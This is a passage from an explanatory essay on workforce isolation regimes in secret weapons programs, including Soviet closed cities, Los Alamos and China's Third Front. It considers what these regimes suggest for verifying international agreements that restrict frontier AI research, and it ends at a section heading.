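# Workforce isolation in secret technical programs, and whether it could be applied to AI engineers

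## What is a workforce isolation regime?

A workforce isolation regime is a set of rules that protects a secret by limiting where a program's staff live, what they know, whom they contact and where they travel. States have imposed such rules mostly on weapons work. The Soviet Union housed its bomb designers in closed cities, which outsiders could enter only with a permit. The United States fenced off Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory of its wartime atomic bomb program, the Manhattan Project. From 1964, China built defence and heavy industry in its remote interior under a program called the Third Front. Milder versions still exist wherever staff need a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information, granted after a background investigation.

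Soviet officials called the wider system the "regime of secrecy". *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison's history of Soviet secrecy, quotes a 1970s KGB training handbook that defined the regime as the rules limiting access to secret documents and activities, and governing how the documents were handled and how people involved with secrets behaved. The term was itself secret and hardly appears in Russian books before 1987. Workforce isolation is the part of such a system that governs people. It is harder than securing documents, because engineers need somewhere to live outside working hours.

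The question has recently arisen for artificial intelligence because several proposals would have states agree to halt or limit frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time and the work of building them. Such an agreement would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. An obvious thing to check is compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train, test or run models, since chips and data centres leave a physical trace. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, too little for any known method to find reliably. Skilled people are scarcer, and Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development in the thousands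 or tens of thousands. A state that broke an agreement would need some of them as well as chips, and they could reveal the violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this possibility, since staff in a secret project may themselves fear what they are building. Scher notes that this approach has a limit, because once AI systems can do the research unaided, a violator will need only the compute.

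### The four controls

Closed residence puts staff in a town or compound that nobody may enter or leave without permission. Arzamas-16, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, is the standard example. By 1948 the authorities had cut it off from the outside world, and they removed its residents from the census, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017). The legal status of such towns is abbreviated in Russian as ZATO.

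Compartmentalization divides a program so that each person learns only what their own task requires. The United States still uses it for its most sensitive military work. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) restricts access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary". Besides a clearance, a candidate must have a valid need to know and must contribute to running or overseeing the program.

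Communication control covers letters, telephone calls and, today, networks. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* records that Los Alamos censored all personal mail from December 1943. Security officials there questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about sending his wife puzzles in code. A state can also restrict communication for its whole population. The average Soviet citizen made fewer than two long-distance calls in 1970, compared with 35 in the United States, partly because the authorities held back direct dialling. Harrison writes that this kept the volume of calls low enough for the KGB to monitor. It also meant that a closed Soviet city had fewer outside communications to cut off than a closed city elsewhere would have had.

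Exit control is a rule that forbids people to leave the country or requires them to get official permission first. Soviet nuclear scientists became free to go abroad only when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Someone under exit control may still live in an ordinary flat in the capital and see friends every evening. China's current limits on travel by some AI researchers are of this type.

### What the controls are for

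The purpose of a regime may be to stop information leaking, to stop people leaving, or to hide the program's existence. Most historical regimes had all three purposes to some degree, but these purposes require different controls and sometimes conflict.

Compartmentalization and communication control provide most of the protection against leaks. An engineer who knows only one component can't carelessly reveal the others. Staff can live at home, and can even resign if they stay silent afterwards, roughly as in today's cleared workplaces. Fences and guards add less protection than they appear to, because a leak needs only one willing insider with legitimate access. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two scientists at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union without knowing of each other, despite the site's guards, censors and severe limits on travel.

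Stopping people from leaving is a different problem, and it can arise even when the program is not secret. The worry is that people who leave will take know-how with them. This includes tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and nobody has written down, so censors cannot intercept it. Exit control, closed residence and pay address this problem directly, whereas compartmentalization only reduces how much someone who leaves can take. When the closed cities ran short of funds after 1991, the American senator Sam Nunn feared that their scientists would sell their services abroad. The US response included a centre in Moscow that paid many former weapons scientists to work on civilian projects.

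Hiding a program's existence is the most demanding of these aims. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) distinguishes shallow secrets, which outsiders know are being kept, from deep secrets, which they don't know exist. He treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it by how many people know, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Each additional person might leak the secret or talk in ways that let outsiders infer it. A few career intelligence officers will keep a secret that might get out if a few government lawyers, whose job is to object, also knew it. Pozen is writing about secrets that governments keep from their own citizens, but the same reasoning applies to secrets kept from foreign inspectors. Civilian researchers recruited from an open field seem more like the lawyers than the intelligence officers.

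The Pentagon runs special access programs at several levels of secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) describes "acknowledged" programs, whose existence officials may admit, and "unacknowledged" programs, whose existence is classified. Only eight senior members of Congress may be told about the most sensitive programs, which are called "waived" programs.

A closed city fits this aim badly because it gathers thousands of people who need food, fuel and post, so the state has to hide the town as well. Soviet officials left such places off the maps. They renamed Arzamas-60 as Arzamas-16 because the 60 might have revealed the laboratory's distance in kilometres from the town of Arzamas. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) traces both the isolation and the evasive language to the Gulag, the Stalinist system of labour camps. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison, 2017) describes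 how secrecy disrupted the camps' business after a 1947 law imposed severe penalties for negligent disclosure. A camp commandant could no longer lawfully tell a supplier, a railway or a bank that his camp existed. Business slowed, and frightened officials wrote to one another for years. No formal solution ever came, so the camps kept running through improvised workarounds. A secret laboratory also has to order supplies, so it could face the same problem.

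Scher distinguishes covert state projects, which inspectors may not suspect, from well-known developers that might secretly do forbidden research. An AI agreement would have to deal with both. In either case, staff are a source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates whistleblowers, who reveal a violation on purpose, from interviewees, who may reveal one by accident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblowing and interviews as highly feasible within a year and suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers. Asylum is of little use to someone who cannot leave the country, so exit control weakens that offer even when its official purpose is only to retain talent. Exit control also has a drawback for the secret-keeper, because observers can learn from a travel ban on particular specialists which ones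 matter.

### Why people accept the controls

Rules like these depend on people complying with them. Etzioni's *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* distinguishes three means of getting compliance. Coercive power uses physical sanctions, including restriction of movement. Remunerative power uses pay, goods and services. Normative power uses esteem, symbols and acceptance by the group. In a secret program, normative power mostly takes the form of belief in the mission.

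Force, pay and appeals to a cause each suit people in a particular state of mind. Force may be the only thing that moves people who are deeply hostile, pay suits people who are weighing up a deal, and appeals to a cause need an audience that already cares about it. For technical programs, the mismatch that matters is using force on people who are already committed to the cause. Etzioni expects this to damage morale, recruitment and communication, all of which a research group needs more than a prison does. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, at first planned to make Los Alamos a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but he backed down because so many of the people it was trying to recruit objected. The scientists who did come accepted a fenced site and, later, censorship.

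Etzioni also suspects that the three means tend to cancel one another out. One of his examples is a wartime survey in which the American sociologist Robert Merton asked 978 people whether buyers of war bonds should get gifts. Half opposed the idea in principle, apparently because a reward diminished the sacrifice. The closed cities combined barbed wire with better housing and a great deal of patriotic pride, so by that logic they should have failed. Yet the residents of Chelyabinsk-65, a plutonium town, voted to stay closed when the government polled them in 1989 and 1999.

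People living inside the fence seem to have seen it differently. One man who grew up there recalled that "city" meant a protected place, which swindlers and beggars could not enter. This is consistent with Etzioni's scheme, in which people's response to power depends partly on whether they think it legitimate. He also concedes that nobody has established how far different kinds of power cancel each other out. It is therefore harder to predict how a new group of staff would react, since the same gate can be a restraint or a benefit depending on what lies outside it.

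### What the controls cost

An isolation regime shrinks the pool of recruits, because some candidates refuse to come and vetting removes others on grounds that may have little to do with loyalty or skill. In 1973 the KGB in Soviet Lithuania turned down about 7 per cent of candidates for clearance. Harrison examined a list of 79 people in one Lithuanian city who held senior posts despite compromising evidence in their files. Of the 128 items against them, three concerned current suspicious behaviour, and nearly all the rest concerned family background or conduct at least twenty years old. He thinks such vetting may have kept out abler people, but does not claim to have proved it. He also notes that managers often went on employing the suspects.

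Secrecy also slows work. At least a third of the paperwork in the Lithuanian KGB's archive from 1954 to 1982 consists of records that track other secret records. Harrison warns that an archive may not reflect how officers spent their time, so the figure is only a rough indication of the burden. Compartments also obstruct ordinary business. In 1948 the Soviet interior ministry refused to confirm to the finance ministry how many prisoners the state budget was paying to maintain.

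Isolation also increases turnover, the share of a workforce that leaves and must be replaced in a given period, and lowers morale among those who remain. Programs must pay for housing and security as well. At Los Alamos, a fence nine and a half feet high, with alarms and 159 floodlights, enclosed the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. The Soviet program paid for residents' comfort too. At one point the people of Chelyabinsk-65 owned between two and twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average citizen elsewhere.

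A program can reduce some of these burdens by accepting more of others. It can spend more on housing and lose fewer people, or forbid departures and accept fewer recruits and less effort. One can therefore learn little from a single low figure, such as low turnover, without knowing what the program spent or gave up to achieve it.

Morale is the hardest of these to reconstruct afterwards. While a regime is running, its own managers and police write most of the records, and staff who know that a censor opens their letters will not complain freely in them. Memoirs come later, mostly from people who stayed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) reports that mail censorship frustrated everyone at Los Alamos, and that many veterans later defended it as essential. Both may be sincere, but the veterans were speaking after the bomb had worked and the war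 was over. The votes in Chelyabinsk-65 have a similar weakness. The voters were those who had remained, many of whom had privileges that depended on the city staying closed, and people who had hated the place enough to leave could not vote. Resignations and refused offers counted at the time are better evidence than recollection, provided that people were free to resign or refuse.

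## How did the Soviet Union keep scientists in closed cities, and what did it cost?

The Soviet Union first isolated scientists by imprisoning them. From the 1930s the Gulag contained secret research laboratories called sharashki. Officials took scientists and engineers from camps and prisons and set them to work on technical problems. They could not quit, because they were serving sentences. *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, a 2018 study of Soviet research towns by Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, describes the sharashki as the earliest of the special enclaves that Soviet leaders came to rely on for innovation.

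The atomic bomb program, which grew quickly after 1945, used prisoners mostly as builders. At Chelyabinsk-65, the plutonium town now called Ozersk, they laid the road and put up the first housing. Officials had orders to use only "trusted" prisoners there, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The orders excluded political prisoners, Germans, Ukrainians and Balts, among others, but officials did not follow them strictly. The physicists, engineers and plant workers who moved to the town were free citizens, at least in law. The state kept them there for years by combining permits with privileges.

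### How a closed city worked

Planners put weapons towns far from large cities and main roads, mostly in forest that screened them from spies. Some lay deep in the Urals and Siberia, beyond the range of enemy bombers. Officials intended Snezhinsk (then Chelyabinsk-70) to duplicate Arzamas-16 (now Sarov). As Schweiger and colleagues explain, the industry could then carry on if an attack destroyed either town, and the two laboratories would compete. The competition may have offset some of the harm of isolation, because each group of designers had at least one set of rivals working on similar problems. The duplication also meant paying for two laboratories and two towns.

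Anyone who wanted to move to a closed city needed KGB clearance. Some specialists had little say in whether they moved, because the Soviet state assigned graduates to their first jobs. In the memoir *100 месяцев в Челябинске-40* ("100 months in Chelyabinsk-40"), Valsky (2005) recalls arriving that way in February 1953 at the plutonium town then code-named Chelyabinsk-40.

Barbed wire and guards surrounded the towns, and sentries checked documents at the gates. Foreigners could not enter at all.

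A closed town's code name combined the name of a provincial centre, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away, with a postal number. Only classified maps showed the town's true location. Siddiqi cites an April 1948 order, preserved in the Ozersk archive, that moved private and official mail to a new system of addresses. Residents also had to keep secret where they lived, even when travelling on holiday.

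The authorities at Arzamas-16 did not trust typists, so scientists wrote every report by hand, using code words for sensitive terms, such as "zero point" for neutron. Informers were everywhere, and the leading scientists had bodyguards around the clock. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov visited in 1949, his colleague Yakov Zeldovich advised him that the less he knew about things that didn't concern him, the better off he would be. Nobody seems to have measured how much research time these precautions used up, but having some of the country's best physicists write out reports by hand must have taken a lot of it.

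### Permission to leave

The rules on leaving are harder to date than the fences. They are usually said to have eased during the 1950s, and the surrounding evidence is consistent with that but doesn't settle the year. According to the introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), the nuclear cities of the 1940s and 1950s were almost totally isolated, and residents needed official permission to leave. A decree of 17 March 1954, which Siddiqi also cites, gave five secret settlements, including Ozersk, the legal status of cities, but that status did not in itself give residents the right to leave. Valsky stopped working in the town in June 1961, after the hundred months of the title, so a specialist could leave for good by then at the latest.

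Whatever eased, the fences and passes stayed. Many residents of the closed cities lived their whole lives without ever leaving.

Restrictions on foreign travel still applied after people left the town. The Soviet Union let few citizens go abroad, and past access to secrets was a standard ground for refusing an exit visa, even to people who had changed jobs years before. Many of those refused were Jews hoping to emigrate, who became known as refuseniks. A graduate who accepted secret work might therefore be giving up the chance to emigrate decades later. Anyone who already hoped to emigrate had good reason to avoid such a job, so the rule probably deterred some potential recruits to the weapons program, even as it protected what existing staff knew.

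### What residents got in return

In exchange, the state offered a better life than most Soviet citizens could get. The shops had more food and a wider choice of goods at reasonable prices. Housing was generally free, apartments were more comfortable, and health care was better. Families at Arzamas-16 were sheltered from military service. The physicist Lev Altshuler, who worked there, called the network of atomic sites a "white archipelago". He remembered that leading researchers earned very large salaries for the time and that their families lacked nothing.

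Accounts usually put the pay supplement for closed-city staff at 15 to 20 per cent, but the introduction to Tikhonov's report records only that workers received higher pay. According to Schweiger and colleagues, Soviet scientists in general earned 10 to 20 per cent more than the average wage, which could easily be mistaken for a premium for living in a closed city. If the 15 to 20 per cent figure is right, it was modest compensation for losing freedom of movement. But cash mattered less in an economy of shortages, where people with money often found nothing to buy, so a well-stocked shop or a free apartment could be worth more than the supplement.

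The offer of better living conditions was also cheap for the state relative to its effect, because the closed cities only had to be better than the poor and underdeveloped regions around them, where living standards were falling by the last years of the USSR. With these advantages, the nuclear and missile enterprises could attract top graduates from the country's most prestigious universities. A government would find it much harder to attract people this way if they could already buy good food and housing wherever they liked.

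In its first years Chelyabinsk-65 lacked basic infrastructure and had high rates of alcoholism. Its plant dumped nuclear waste into the Techa River, which caused a health crisis in the town and in the villages downstream. The comforts came only after Stalin's death in 1953, when architects arrived to design new apartments, shops and cinemas. Until then, staff stayed largely because they were compelled to and because they believed in the work. Some of that belief was evidently real. Nikolai Rabotnov, who lived there, remembered feeling sure that "within our barbed labyrinth, I inhaled the air of freedom!"

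*Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown's comparison of Ozersk with the American plutonium town at Hanford, helps to explain why Ozersk's residents voted to keep the fence. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History draws on her account. Half of the nuclear scientists said they would refuse to stay if the city opened, so removing the control might have increased turnover. One resident was proud of having been trusted with a place there and saw the permit as a mark of status, which opening the city would have taken away.

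Safety and well-stocked shops mattered too. Life expectancy in the town was above the national average despite the plutonium plant, probably partly because of better health care and the selection of residents, so the figure does not show that the plant was harmless. It is also easy to say in a survey that you would leave if the town opened, and nobody tested this because Ozersk stayed closed. Still, the answers suggest that after forty years the town had filled with people who liked it partly because it was closed. They are a poor guide to how staff would respond in their first year at a newly closed site.

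### What the science cities can tell us

The best statistical evidence on whether this system produced good research concerns a larger group of places, the science cities. The Soviet government built these 95 towns, or developed them from existing settlements, around research institutes. Most specialised in military fields such as nuclear physics, aerospace and ballistics. Schweiger and colleagues studied whether these towns were still different two decades after the Soviet Union ended.

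Planners often put research institutes in regions that were already industrial and well educated, so simply comparing science cities with the rest of Russia would mislead. The economists instead paired each science city with an ordinary town that had been similar when the program was expanding. They compared towns on characteristics including population in 1959, defence plants and research institutes in 1947, universities, climate, and distance from railways and the Soviet border. They combined these into a single measure of how different two towns were, the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much each characteristic varies and how the characteristics vary together, and matched each science city with the town at the shortest distance.

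The towns that officials passed over show roughly what the science cities would have become without the program, provided officials chose between similar places for secrecy, safety from attack or political convenience. If they chose places with better prospects that the data don't capture, the comparison overstates the program's effect. The economists could not find systematic official records of how the sites were chosen, so they rely on historical research instead. They calculated that a factor missing from the data would have had to raise a town's odds of selection almost fourfold to undermine the patent results.

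The table gives the main estimates, first for all the matched science cities and then without the 14 towns that the Russian government began supporting directly again in the 2000s. The patents are applications to the European Patent Office, with credit for each split among its inventors.

| Difference from matched ordinary towns | All matched science cities | Without the 14 newly supported towns |
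|---|---|---|
| Share of residents with a university degree, 2010 | +4.7 percentage points | +3.9 percentage points |
| Patents per town, 2006–2015 | +9.8 | +5.0 |
| Share of jobs in research and IT, 2010 | +1.9 percentage points | +1.2 percentage points |
| Monthly pay in research and IT, 2010 | +5,900 roubles | +6,700 roubles |

A large part of the advantage in patents comes from towns that the state was once again funding, though the advantage in skills and pay hardly depends on them. Without those towns, the estimated advantage falls by about half for total patents and by about 70 per cent for patents per resident with a postgraduate qualification. The economists suggest that Russian innovation may still depend heavily on state money, that the government may have picked the strongest towns to support again, or both.

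Schweiger and colleagues think the rest of the advantage lasted because skilled people stayed where they were and made one another more productive. They keep this explanation in the version published in 2022. Municipal budgets give little support to the idea that Moscow was still subsidising these towns, because they received no more in government transfers than the towns they were matched with. Among residents born after 1965, the gap in university education was still about 60 per cent as large as among older residents, so the ageing Soviet generation doesn't account for all of it. People may also have stayed because moving was hard. Russia kept a system of internal visas until the early 2000s, and few people migrated within the country in the 1990s.

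None of this measures the effect of isolation itself. An appendix that Schweiger and colleagues published with the 2022 version marks only 23 of the 95 science cities as closed at some point, based on Russian Wikipedia. Some closed towns did no research, and many of these were military bases. The economists deliberately matched each science city that had been closed with another closed town, so that both had been under similar restrictions. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of research investment, but it cancels out any effect of the closure.

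The study provides the least evidence about the most isolated cities. Its matching excluded five closed science cities that had no suitable match. Four of them, Lesnoy, Seversk, Zelenogorsk and Zheleznogorsk, were among the ten cities that made Soviet nuclear weapons. The Russian statistical office does not publish pay data for closed cities, so the pay results cover only open towns. European patents filed after 2006 also reveal little about how well people worked in the 1950s on weapons that nobody could patent abroad. The study is good evidence that gathering talented people and spending heavily on them has lasting effects, but it doesn't show whether those people would have done better or worse if the cities had been open.

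### When the money stopped

When the Soviet Union ended, scientists in the closed cities lost their privileges, but most of the fences stayed up. Russia's spending on research and development fell from about 2 per cent of GDP in 1990 to 0.74 per cent in 1992, and GDP itself shrank by about half in the first years of the transition. Scientists' wages dropped to 65 per cent of the national average, and about half of research and development jobs disappeared.

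The ten nuclear cities were badly exposed because they had so few other employers. *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* (Sokova) reports that wages arrived months late and that nuclear workers repeatedly went on strike in the mid-1990s to get their back pay. The food supply, once the envy of the surrounding region, also failed. *Nuclear Cities Face Uncertainty* (Widener, 2001) found that shop shelves were often bare and that residents, still living behind tall fences, relied on their gardens for food.

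On 30 October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the theoretical physicist who directed the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, died by suicide in his office. Many of his staff had not been paid for about five months, and he had taken out bank loans to pay them, according to *Suicide and Resignation at Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* in Physics Today. His deputy said the centre had written to the president, the prime minister and parliament and received no reply (Reeves, 1996, *Bills drive top Russian scientist to suicide*). The unpaid wages are not in doubt, but accounts differ on how certain his motive is. The sociologist Theodore Gerber later wrote, in a memo for the academic network PONARS Eurasia, that Nechai killed himself because he could not get his employees paid. A physicist at the laboratory called this "possibly the main reason", and his motives might never be known, according to the Physics Today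 article.

Despite all this, a surprising number of people stayed. In early 1997 the laboratories at Sarov and Snezhinsk had about 75 per cent of their 1980s staff, whereas Russian research as a whole had lost about half its jobs. The two figures cover slightly different years, and a laboratory can replace people who leave, but the difference is large. Staff may have stayed without being content, because they lived in towns with one main employer, in a country where moving was difficult.

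Foreign money also helped. The International Science and Technology Center, a Moscow centre for former weapons scientists, was supporting 1,300 of the 5,000 scientists at Snezhinsk. Weapons design had shrunk to less than a fifth of the two laboratories' work, so they had retained their people better than their original program.

Isolation then made it harder for the cities to recover. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to create civilian jobs in the nuclear cities, starting with Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk. Sokova lists restricted access and remoteness among the main obstacles to private investment, along with an unstable legal and economic climate. Investors who need a permit to visit a factory have a reason to build it elsewhere. In 1998 the Russian government also began letting the cities keep their tax revenue, but outside firms registered there to avoid tax, and local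 officials were accused of taking kickbacks for allowing it. The government ended the benefit in 2001. Because the state had built each town for a single purpose, it now had to subsidise them or let them fail.

### Did the scientists want to leave?

Western governments feared that Russian scientists would take their skills abroad, and two surveys examined how likely this was. Neither directly measured what closed-city scientists would do if they were free to leave and had a job offer.

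The sociologist Valentin Tikhonov surveyed staff in five nuclear cities, including Sarov, Snezhinsk and Seversk, and at three missile enterprises. The Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) summarises the results without giving sample sizes. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 per cent of employees earned less than 50 dollars a month. About 58 per cent of the experts had taken second jobs, and 89 per cent said their living conditions had worsened since 1992. Yet only 14 per cent wanted to work outside Russia, and 6 per cent were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent said the main thing was to be paid, since this would be work and not robbery or murder.

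The missile specialists seemed less desperate than the nuclear specialists but more willing to leave the country. Only 28 per cent had second jobs and 67 per cent reported worse economic conditions, but 25 per cent wanted to emigrate and 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military complex. The missile towns were in or near open cities and had been less restricted than the nuclear towns, so isolation may have been part of the reason the nuclear specialists were more attached to home. The nuclear specialists may also have had fewer contacts abroad, or skills that fewer lawful employers wanted. And people with long experience of informers might hesitate to tell an interviewer that they would like to take their knowledge to another country. The summary uses different wording for the two groups' wish to leave, so the gap between 14 and 25 per cent is weak evidence of a real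 difference.

Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at an American weapons laboratory, ran the other survey with Gerber. They questioned more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about one in five would consider working in a "rogue" state (Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea). The survey missed the nuclear weapons laboratories because the Ministry of Atomic Energy had refused access to its institutes, as Ball explained in a 2004 lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. The respondents worked elsewhere, in fields that could be relevant to weapons, so the abstract's description of them as weapons scientists is misleading here.

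Among respondents who had received Western grants, 12 per cent were willing to move to one of the four countries, compared with 25 per cent of those who had never applied or whose applications had failed. Ball took this as evidence that the grant programs worked. They may well have, but the programs did not award grants at random. Scientists who win foreign grants probably have better prospects and more contacts in the West to begin with, which would also make a job in North Korea less appealing. Past work on weapons made no difference to respondents' willingness to go.

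Most of the scientists surveyed approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, even though their profession had only recently gained the freedom to emigrate. This suggests that people who might be subject to exit controls can still see them as somewhat legitimate, at least when they think their colleagues' knowledge is dangerous. But many respondents had never worked on weapons, so they could endorse the controls without expecting to be subject to them.

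Scientists who said they would consider leaving did not necessarily leave. The introduction to Tikhonov's report describes only one known attempt by a large group. In 1992 missile experts from Miass boarded a plane for Pyongyang at a Moscow airport, and the authorities took them off at the last minute. Some of the group had reportedly visited North Korea beforehand to look at working conditions. The introduction reports no concrete evidence of other departures, although Physics Today had earlier reported a "brain drain" from the weapons laboratories, mainly to the United States, Europe, the Middle East and China. Emigration from the nuclear towns seems to have stayed fairly low, with a peak in 1996. But loyalty alone doesn't explain the low numbers, because the Miass case shows that Russia still stopped some people at the border after the general Soviet restrictions had ended. Scientists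 could also pass on expertise without travelling once they had telephones, fax machines and computer networks.

Replacing staff was a slower and less dramatic problem for the laboratories than losing them. Most of the people who emigrated from the nuclear towns were under forty. Ball's respondents saw the shortage of young people entering science as a crisis, and Tikhonov warned that Russia would find it increasingly hard to recruit and train the experts it needed to keep its nuclear arsenal safe. The old offer could still attract people whose alternatives were poor enough. One resident of Sarov, which remains closed, said she had come for its university because her small town didn't have one.

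## What happened to the skilled workers China moved inland in the Third Front?

China's Third Front moved skilled workers from the country's best cities to mountain valleys that often had no housing yet, and it had little to pay them with. The Soviet closed cities, by contrast, kept their staff partly by offering a better life than people could find nearby. Few Third Front workers could move back while Mao Zedong was alive, because the state decided where people lived and worked. During the market reforms that followed, people with qualifications or connections returned to the cities, and some of the factories moved too.

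In April 1964 China's General Staff reported that most of the country's industry was in fourteen big coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. According to Meyskens's *Mao's Third Front*, Mao responded by proposing the Third Front, a second industrial base deep in the interior. Deng Xiaoping and other leaders had planned to concentrate on farming, consumer goods and the coast, since the country was still recovering from a famine that had killed about 30 million people. They backed Mao firmly only in August, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident made war with the United States seem close.

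That month three senior officials issued a report that banned new industrial projects in fifteen large cities and told factories, universities and research institutes to move inland. Nearly 400 state enterprises eventually left the coastal cities. New plants had to be near mountains, dispersed and hidden, and some went into caves. Planners wanted the plants to survive an attack as well as stay secret, so they relied on distance and terrain, which accounted for much of the workers' isolation. They scattered factories, and sometimes the parts of a single factory, among separate valleys, whereas Soviet planners had gathered scientists in towns.

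Between 1964 and 1980 the Third Front took nearly 40 per cent of China's spending on capital construction, meaning new plants, railways and other fixed assets. Published totals for its cost differ tenfold. Meyskens gives 20.5 billion yuan in his book, while Chongqing Daily's *西南铝* (2024), an article about an aluminium plant built under the program, gives 205.2 billion. The larger figure is almost certainly right. Both totals cover capital construction, and Chinese writers count such sums in units of 100 million yuan, so a translator can easily drop a zero. In *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years*, the economist Naughton (2024) also remembers reading, in 1982, a Chinese author's complaint that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the program, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 20.5 billion.

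Meyskens estimates that about 15 million workers took part, but how many came from cities is less certain. *Afterlives of the Third Front* (Kendall and Meyskens, 2024) puts the number at four million, alongside 11 million temporary construction workers from the countryside. Meyskens's essay *The Third Front Campaign* gives only about one million. The higher figure seems better founded, since *Afterlives* traces it to a detailed calculation in Meyskens's book. Either way, most of the 15 million were villagers doing heavy labour. *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China* (Meyskens, 2015) reports that railway building alone used about 5.5 million people, more than 80 per cent of them from rural militias. Engineers and experienced factory workers were a minority, but they were the hardest for China to replace.

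### Who went, and why

The government never announced the program, so people usually heard of it when their workplace told them that Mao had ordered it. Officials first checked each candidate's political background and turned away anyone who had foreign contacts or was classified as a landlord, rich peasant, counterrevolutionary or rightist. As in the Soviet Union, this vetting may have kept out some able people, and people could get round it. One retiree from a Third Front electronics plant recalled lying about his family's background to get a permanent job.

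The Party presented selection as a privilege, and some people saw it that way. Party members and young people who had grown up under the new state were often eager to go, especially after Mao declared that he would not sleep well until the Third Front was built. Naughton says that the very best workers at the No. 1 Auto Works in Changchun, then China's only real car and truck factory, competed for places at its new sister plant, the No. 2 Auto Works, in the mountains of Hubei province. They wanted to go because they expected the new plant to be the focus of the industry's development and a good place to build a career.

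This account may rest partly on an interview that Naughton cites, which a former manager of the plant gave in 2018, about half a century later. If the account is right, the Third Front cost more than the official totals suggest, because a budget records workers' wages but not what they would have produced if they had stayed where they were. It also leaves out what relocated machines would have produced, and some of China's most sophisticated equipment went inland too.

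*Ordinary Life Within an Extraordinary Project*, a 2025 article by Kendall, a researcher on Chinese culture, describes how Third Front transfers harmed the Beijing Tube Factory, a leading electronics plant. The factory's first official Third Front task was to send about 800 workers and 300 pieces of machinery to the southwest, along with beds, chairs and tables. It then sent staff to a new semiconductor plant in Guizhou, and more staff and imported Japanese equipment to factories in two other inland cities. These transfers devastated its own semiconductor production, which had only just begun.

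Many other city workers were distressed to be chosen. They were leaving the industrial northeast or the coast for poor, remote places, and they did not know whether there would be doctors or decent schools, or when they would see their families again. Workers and relatives wept at the railway stations while officials played revolutionary songs. Workers were supposed to accept transfer orders willingly, and complaining about hardship was politically incorrect, so it is hard to tell how many of the volunteers were enthusiastic and how many thought it unwise to object.

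For rural people the same job could be a step up. A villager hired for construction might keep about six yuan a month after his home village took its share of his wages, at a time when average rural earnings were 11 to 15 yuan a year. The few who became permanent employees also gained the welfare benefits of a state enterprise. At one electronics plant in Guizhou, about half of the first 600 workers were local recruits. Many had only a middle-school education, and their factories sent them to Beijing, Nanjing or Tianjin for technical training, some for as long as three years. Some of the Third Front's skilled workers were thus trained for it, which partly offset the older factories' loss of skilled staff. Local recruitment also meant that a plant could depend on people who had never known better conditions and had fewer reasons to leave.

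### Life in the valleys

Many recruits expected a factory but arrived at a building site. Meyskens describes people sleeping in tents or in the open, then in huts of rammed earth with thatched roofs. They drank from streams and lived mostly on rice porridge and pickled vegetables, with a little meat about once a month. A woman who came from Beijing told Kendall that people in her group burst into tears when they saw the conditions in Guizhou and begged their leaders to send them back.

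The state tried to make up for this with ideology. Managers organised workers into military units and described construction targets as battles. Workers began the day with calisthenics and attended regular readings from Mao on the need to think like a soldier. In Etzioni's terms, the program relied on normative power backed by coercion, and it offered city workers little pay. Meyskens judges that the campaigns helped people make sense of hardship but never silenced their discontent.

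They could also backfire. In 1966, Mao began the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and among intellectuals. Some Third Front workers used its language to blame their assignment and living conditions on "capitalist roaders" among their managers. Party leaders said such criticism came from people collaborating with foreign enemies, and they suppressed it harder after clashes on the Soviet border in 1969.

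Separation from relatives was one of the most lasting complaints, and secrecy probably made it worse. Workers were not supposed to tell their families where the factory was, and gave a post office box number as their address. Those who brought children worried that poor factory schools would leave them stuck in the mountains for life. An employer that isolates its staff also has to deal with problems that would be solved in a city without anyone planning it. Young men, for example, had trouble finding wives. A memoir cited in Meyskens's article on Shanghai's smaller version of the Third Front, in neighbouring provinces, has a title that translates roughly as "placing newspaper advertisements to find girlfriends for unmarried male workers".

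Conditions did improve. Kendall dates the change to the early 1970s, at least in Guizhou, while Meyskens puts it later in the decade. Completed factories had shops, baths, clinics and kindergartens, and people joked that one had everything except a crematorium. Kendall argues that these were ordinary features of the *danwei*, the Chinese work unit that gave employees housing and welfare as well as a job. A remote factory had to provide more of them because there was no city nearby to do so. This took up managers' attention as well as money. From the late 1970s, writers in the *People's Daily* complained that factory bosses could not concentrate on production because they were busy with housing, schooling and even marriages.

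Many city workers still wanted to go home despite the better conditions. They rarely could, because China's residence permits gave city dwellers far more benefits than villagers, and officials very seldom approved a move to a more important city. The permit system kept workers in place much as fences did in the Soviet closed cities, and it covered the whole country. A plant could therefore keep nearly all its staff even when many of them were miserable.

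### Pride and resignation

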